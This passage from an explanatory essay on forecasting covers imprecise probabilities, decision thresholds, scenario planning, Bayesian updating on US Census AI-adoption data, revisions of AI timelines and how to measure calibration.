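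In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, vmasrani, a machine-learning researcher, quotes this example and denies that the choice implies a probability. The president can think of several options, look for objections to each, and choose the one that best withstands them. People can also invent new options, as vmasrani did by suggesting part-time work or leave to a friend who couldn't decide whether to quit his job.

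Looking for objections is good advice, and it easily rules out the banana plantations. But suppose an alert would help in an attack but might provoke peaceful visitors. Then there are serious objections both to issuing the alert and to not issuing it, and their weight depends on how likely an attack is. vmasrani would keep looking for objections until one option is left, but the choice has to be made before the saucer lands tomorrow.

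The reply about choices is also too strong, because a choice usually shows only a minimum or maximum for the probability someone has in mind. If the president orders the alert, we learn that he thinks an attack is likely enough to justify the alert, but not whether he would say 5% or 50%.

People sometimes make choices that no single probability fits. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg devised, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely than red. They seem to prefer bets where they know the chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that some experiments find this pattern less often than people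 assume, and that some people may choose this way because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage.

### Holding a range

Many philosophers think people can hold a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which every member has an exact probability, and the person's belief is the set of those probabilities. In Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of one third, but their probabilities for blue range from zero to two thirds.

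Elga explains the appeal of imprecise credences with an example in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence doesn't favour 18% over 54% or 91% as the probability that the next object is more toothpaste. The philosopher James Joyce argues that even someone with unlimited time to think should have an imprecise credence when the evidence is this unspecific. This differs from giving a number and saying how resilient it is, because Joyce thinks the evidence doesn't support any single number.

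Elga disagrees. In his argument, a person is offered two bets on the same event, such as rain tomorrow, one right after the other, and knows in advance that both are coming.

| | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Someone who cares only about money and has an exact probability should accept Bet A if that probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so this person never rejects both bets. If someone's credence is instead the range from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected payoff at some values in the range and a negative one at others. The natural view is that this person may accept or reject either bet. They may then reject both and give up the guaranteed $5 from accepting both.

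One way out is to bet as if the probability were the middle of the range, here 45%. The person would then pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. But Elga points out that it is odd for evidence to support an exact price if it is too vague to support an exact probability.

Another solution is to require anyone who rejects Bet A to accept Bet B. Elga objects that the possible gains and losses from Bet B are the same whether or not the person has already turned down Bet A. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

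A more cautious rule is to work out the expected result of each option for every probability in the range, then choose the option whose worst expected result is best. Bet A alone would have an expected loss of $5 if the chance of rain were 80%, so anyone following this rule who has accepted Bet A will add Bet B to secure the $5 gain. Someone who foresees this will accept both. Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument does not defeat this rule, though following it sometimes means paying to avoid useful information.

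Other philosophers reject more of the argument. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) say that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that someone with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga hasn't proved his case. Carr (2019) is closer to Elga. She thinks a person can keep exact probabilities while being unsure which of them the evidence supports.

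The dispute remains open, but the two bets show how preferring a range can lead to bad decisions. Someone who turns down a precaution because the risk may be low, and then turns down an investment because the risk may be high, could end up worse off whether or not the risk materializes. They should consider the two decisions together.

### What a decision needs

A person often doesn't need to settle on a number, because many decisions depend only on whether the probability is above some threshold. Suppose a translator can take a 3,000-euro course that would save her 20,000 euros of income if AI takes over routine translation within three years. On average, the course pays for itself if the probability p satisfies

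$$p > \frac{3{,}000}{20{,}000} = 15\%$$

If her range is 20% to 60%, the course is worth booking at every value in that range, so she doesn't need to settle on one. She should also check the estimate that the course would save her 20,000 euros. If it would save her only half as much, the threshold would rise to 30%, which is inside her range.

If her range is 5% to 30%, the decision depends on where in the range the probability lies, so more research may be worthwhile. Suppose a few days of research would move her estimate to either 5% or 30%, and she thinks these are equally likely. Without the research, her estimate is 17.5%, so she takes the course and pays 3,000 euros. After the research, she still takes the course if her estimate is 30%, but if it is 5%, she skips the course and faces an average loss of 1,000 euros. Her average cost is then 2,000 euros, so the research is worth up to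 1,000 euros. With the 20% to 60% range, research that only moved her estimate within the range would be worth nothing for this decision.

This calculation needs a probability for each possible result of the research, so a range alone isn't enough to estimate the value of more thought. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), risk scientists may similarly give decision makers an interval of probabilities and describe how strong the knowledge behind it is, to help them decide whether to gather more data.

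Regulators who receive a range still have to decide how to use it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that using the top of the range deliberately overestimates the risk as a precaution, while using the bottom avoids unnecessary rules but may underestimate the risk. The choice depends on who would be harmed by each mistake, so regulators would still have to make it even with a better forecast.

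Thresholds help least with human extinction, where the possible loss is so great that even a tiny risk can justify expensive action. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost if it removes a risk of more than 1 in 10,000. The median estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and experts were both far above this. The public's median was also above it when people answered in percentages, but far below it when they answered in the form "1 in X". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with Yann LeCun's of effectively zero, and almost any threshold lies between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most convincing here, because the policy would depend on whom the government asked and how.

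*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth, without predicting the risk itself. Knowing the highest acceptable risk doesn't show whether the real risk exceeds it, but people who disagree about the real risk can still discuss how much anyone should accept.

### Planning for several futures

Organisations can also plan without agreeing on probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan for human-level AI as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan, which they prepare for even though they may disagree about how likely it is. Governments would prepare for several AI futures and decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help.

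The translator could also imagine three futures and estimate what each of her options would cost her in each future, in euros and including lost income.

| | Little changes | AI takes over routine work | AI takes over nearly all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Take the course | 3,000 | 3,000 | 63,000 |
| Retrain for another job | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

If she wants the best worst case, she should retrain, because she then never loses more than 15,000 euros, and she can work this out without probabilities. But if she had left out the last future as far-fetched, she would have chosen the course by the same rule, with a worst case of 3,000 euros.

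So the answer depends on which futures are listed, and choosing them already requires judging how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to choose scenarios that are "plausible" and "consequential", and calling a scenario plausible is a judgement about its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same kind of judgement when they note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Nobody can prepare for everything, and an organisation that spends half its budget on one scenario has given it a great deal of weight, whether or not anyone wrote down a percentage.

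The translator can state her judgement as a probability, q, that AI takes over nearly all translation. The course then costs her 3,000 + 60,000q euros on average and retraining costs 15,000, so the course is cheaper if q is below 20%. If she ignores the possibility of a takeover, she chooses the course, as if q were below 20%, and if she prepares for the worst, she retrains, as if q were above 20%. She doesn't have to decide between 3% and 8%, because the course is cheaper at both.

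Scenarios are useful even before anyone estimates probabilities, because they can reveal futures that a single forecast leaves out. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends working out the paths from a hazard to harm and then estimating how likely each one is, which it says can reduce the uncertainty. The translator might also find a better option, such as taking the course now and retraining only if her two largest clients stop sending her work. That plan depends less on her current estimate, as long as the warning comes early enough for her to retrain.

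## Updating the estimate and keeping score

The translator who plans to retrain only if her two largest clients leave has decided in advance what would change her mind. Someone who estimates a probability also has to decide how much each piece of news should change it, and needs to keep a record to check later whether those changes made the estimate more accurate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. The forecaster multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the news was if the event is coming with how probable it was if it isn't:

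$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{news} \mid \text{event})}{P(\text{news} \mid \text{no event})}$$

An estimate of 55% means odds of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. News that is twice as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't doubles those odds to 2.44, a probability of 71%. The same news would raise an estimate of 5% to only 9.5%.

As with a company leader's prediction of AGI, it is easy to forget the bottom half of the fraction, the probability of seeing the evidence if the shift doesn't happen. Suppose an impressive demonstration next year is 90% likely if AI will outperform professionals in every occupation by 2040, but still 75% likely if AI stalls just short of that. The ratio is 1.2, so the demonstration should raise a 25% estimate to 29%.

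### The Census figures since July

The 44% estimate for the question about US firms used data up to July 2026, when 22% of firms reported using AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's table of Census Bureau figures, gives 23.8% for early September and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October. All three adoption curves had predicted about 23.2% for October, so the higher figure can't show which of them is right. It is evidence about the pace of adoption, because the share had not risen so much in any earlier ten-week period under the broader wording.

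One way to judge its strength is to rerun the earlier calculation, with the October figure in place of July's and the same weights.

| Model | Weight | Probability with July's figure | Probability with October's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20% | 44% | 72% |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 20% | 72% | 86% |
| S-curve, ceiling 60% | 20% | 42% | 68% |
| Earlier office technologies | 25% | 33% | 33% |
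| All of these are wrong | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Total | 100% | 44% | 58% |

The odds rise from 0.79 to 1.38, so the new figure acts like a likelihood ratio of just under 1.8.

The forecaster can check the estimate against the earlier promise to move to 60% if the share reached 30% by the end of 2027, and to 30% if it didn't. At the new pace the share would be about 34% by then, so reaching 30% now looks perhaps 80% likely. The weighted average of the two later estimates is then 54%, so about 55% seems reasonable.

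Using both methods in turn is a mistake because it counts the same evidence twice. Someone who reruns the curves with the October figure and gets 58%, then multiplies the odds by 1.8 because that figure was so strong, will arrive at 71%.

The five readings from August to early October all measure the same rise, so they aren't five separate pieces of news either. According to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, each firm answers only once every twelve weeks, so neighbouring surveys question different firms and their random errors are mostly separate. But multiplying the odds by 1.3 for each reading would count the same rise five times, taking the forecaster from 44% to 74%.

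Firms had also predicted part of the rise. Between December and May, 20% to 23% of them told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months. Such plans used to be too optimistic. TechInformed reports that in late 2023 firms expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%. Recent plans have been close to actual use. A forecaster who had already relied on these plans should not change the estimate for a reading of 23%, only for any excess above it.

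Applying Bayes' rule carefully won't correct for the survey's low response rate, which was about 16% in one pooled period, according to a description published by the National Academies. If firms that use AI became more willing to answer, the reported share of firms using it could rise without any change in adoption.

In late September President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Since 19 October the Census Bureau has asked firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The share of firms answering yes was 24.2% in the first results under the new wording and 25.0% in the latest, which cover the two weeks to 1 November.

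The dip to 24.2% is poor evidence that adoption fell. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% at the same time, while "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase in "do not know" answers.

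The 2030 question is void only if the Bureau broadens or narrows the set of uses it asks about. The new wording still covers any business function, so the question arguably stands. However, the new examples, such as marketing and coding, may remind some owners of uses they had forgotten. It is best to record that ruling now, while nobody knows which answer it will favour.

### Learning or following the mood

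The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its dates in April, August and November 2026. The April revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Eli Lifland's date moved by a similar amount.

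In August the group changed its method, though its dates hardly moved. It had relied on METR's time horizons, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo's median guess was that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain equal to 1 times their unaided speed. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and would reach 19 times their unaided speed, making them twenty times as fast, when the automated coder arrived. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which points to May 2028. Adjusted surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027.

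All three measures gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The group admits that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fitted its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results first. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be.

The November change was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had thought events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. AI reaches that level roughly when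 a company would prefer a staff of AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Subtracting the November date from the April one would be misleading, because they are for different milestones and because the group has assumed since August that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen also has to allow for a deliberate slowdown.

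At least some of the change in dates was a response to evidence. METR's estimate could have shown no acceleration, in which case the dates should have moved later.

The size of the change is harder to defend. Someone who raised their probability of such an AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 60% would be treating METR's estimate as 4.5 times as likely if the AI is coming by then as if it isn't. That is a lot for one estimate with a wide range, about one company whose staff surveys had already influenced the August forecast. If METR's figure partly reflects the same impressions that the staff reported, the forecaster has counted some of that evidence twice.

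In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks the move towards earlier dates is right, but that people should have made much of that change months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their pace. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Both complaints can be fair, because they may apply to different people. Forecasters can tell which applies to them only if they wrote down beforehand what they expected METR to find.

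Estimates also change when no new information has arrived. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* said his views lay between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked his own numbers, found that this wasn't accurate, and remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Correcting a number after more thought is legitimate, but it shows that the number had little resilience.

New data doesn't always make a forecaster more certain. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of evidence should narrow the range of dates. The project replied that it should on average, but that the range could widen if the dates moved later, because the probability would spread over more years.

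Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" went the other way, moving later between August 2025 and July 2026, even though AI was beating many forecasters' expectations at the time. Some of that delay may be arithmetic rather than a failure to learn. If a person thinks a technology that hasn't yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each month, their median date is always the same distance away. Eleven months without the technology then move the date back by eleven months, even if the person's opinion hasn't changed. A smaller delay would mean they had become more optimistic. Metaculus's date also comes from a crowd, and the people forecasting in July may not be the ones who forecast the previous August.

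### Shane Legg's unchanged forecast

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has kept nearly the same forecast for human-level AI for well over a decade. In a blog post in December 2009, he gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. He also predicted that sceptics would deny human-level AI had arrived when it did. At the end of 2011 he kept both dates and described the forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards later dates. He restated his forecast in November 2026.

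The passing of 2025 doesn't prove him wrong, because even the most likely year in a wide distribution is not very likely. A log-normal curve with his two dates, measured from the start of 2012, puts about half the probability before the end of 2026. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, the median of the remaining distribution is around 2031, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is about 27%.

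So someone who held that distribution in 2011, and has learned nothing since except that the AI hasn't arrived, should now give a later date. To still put an even chance on its arriving by the end of 2028, they need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. Recent progress may well be strong enough evidence. But when a forecast stays the same for fifteen years, the dates alone don't show whether the forecaster ignored passing moods or the evidence itself.

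### A forecast log

A forecaster who keeps a log can answer this kind of question. The log should record the exact wording of each question, the date, the probability and the reasons. The forecaster should add a new line for each change and leave the old lines unchanged. For the question about US firms, the log might begin like this.

| Date | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| End of July 2026 | 44% | Three adoption curves, mixed with the history of earlier office technologies |
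| 22 October 2026 | 55% | The share reached 24.6%, about 1.4 points above the curves |
| 5 November 2026 | 55% | The Bureau renamed AI; the same uses still count, so the question stands |

The main question will take four years to resolve, so the log should also include shorter-term questions that bear on it. One is whether the share will reach 27% in any survey period that ends by 31 March 2027. The share would reach 26% by then at the pace measured in July and more than 28% at the pace measured in October, so the answer will help show whether the autumn's faster growth lasted. For the 2040 question, the forecaster already has a shorter-term question about week-long research tasks by the end of 2028. An even earlier test would be whether METR's next estimate of an AI company's pace is above or below twice the historical rate.

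### How long calibration takes to measure

Suppose that of the events to which someone gives 80%, only 70% happen. That is a serious degree of overconfidence, but a short log won't reveal it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent forecasts needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + 0.84\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.8 - 0.7}\right)^2 \approx 137$$

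The two square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance if the true rate were 80% or 70%, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve. Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If events you gave a 90% chance happen 70% of the time, 24 forecasts are enough, but if events you gave an 80% chance happen 75% of the time, you need more than 500.

All 137 forecasts have to be at about 80% and have to resolve, which takes sixteen months at two a week. The results of technology forecasts are also correlated, like the four AI results in the 2022 tournament. By the formula for forecasters who share errors, if every pair of results has a correlation of 0.01, even an unlimited number of forecasts provides no more information than 100 independent ones. A log made up entirely of AI questions may therefore never provide the equivalent of 137 independent forecasts. It helps to add questions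 about elections, the weather, delivery dates and anything else that one burst of AI progress won't affect.

### Whether training helps

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the superforecasters, tested a short course that taught people to look for base rates, average estimates and avoid common biases. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) found that the course improved both calibration and discrimination. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) followed the training over four years of tournaments. The course took less than an hour, and each year the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of the untrained. That would improve a score of 0.20 by one or two hundredths, which is worthwhile for an hour's training. The benefit lasted for months, though the questions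 themselves also resolved within months.

People seem to learn much less from simply finding out what happened. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which neither outcome feedback nor proper scoring rules improved calibration. Most of the older training programmes, including that of Stone and colleagues (2023), instead combined instruction with feedback on each person's own errors. This suggests that marking each forecast right or wrong isn't enough. Every few months, the log's owner should also work out how often the events they gave an 80% chance happened.

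In the 2026 experiment, three hundred novices estimated the probability that white blood cells shown in images were cancerous. They first judged 100 images with feedback, then practised with predictions from an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally judged new images on their own. During the AI practice, some saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Others saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and the rest saw only the AI's verdict.

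Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, one component of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' errors hardly changed. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The people whose calibration improved seem mainly to have learned to give fewer extreme answers.

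That is useful for anyone who exaggerates, but half the cells were cancerous, so the lesson may not apply to technologies with a low base rate. The experiment also can't show whether the improvement would last a year or carry over to an unrelated task.

### From short questions to long ones

Older research suggests such transfer is limited. In experiments Lichtenstein and Fischhoff published in 1980, people made hundreds of probability judgements and received detailed feedback on their calibration. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others.

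There is even less evidence that accuracy on short-range forecasts carries over to long-range ones. Superforecasters' results on events 300 days away are little evidence of how well they can forecast 2040, and in the 2022 tournament short-run accuracy was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk. A forecast can also go well at first because a trend continued, even if the forecaster didn't understand what would end it. Lifland and Kokotajlo allow for this when they grade *AI 2027*. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would put its jump from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. But they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later, which would delay the jump further.

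A record on short-term questions is therefore more useful for finding faults in a person's forecasting than for justifying trust in their long-range estimates. If events they give 90% happen only 75% of the time, on questions that resolve within months and with good feedback, they have no reason to think their 90% for 2040 is any better. Perfect calibration on those questions would rule out one common fault, but they still wouldn't know whether their view of AI in 2040 is right.
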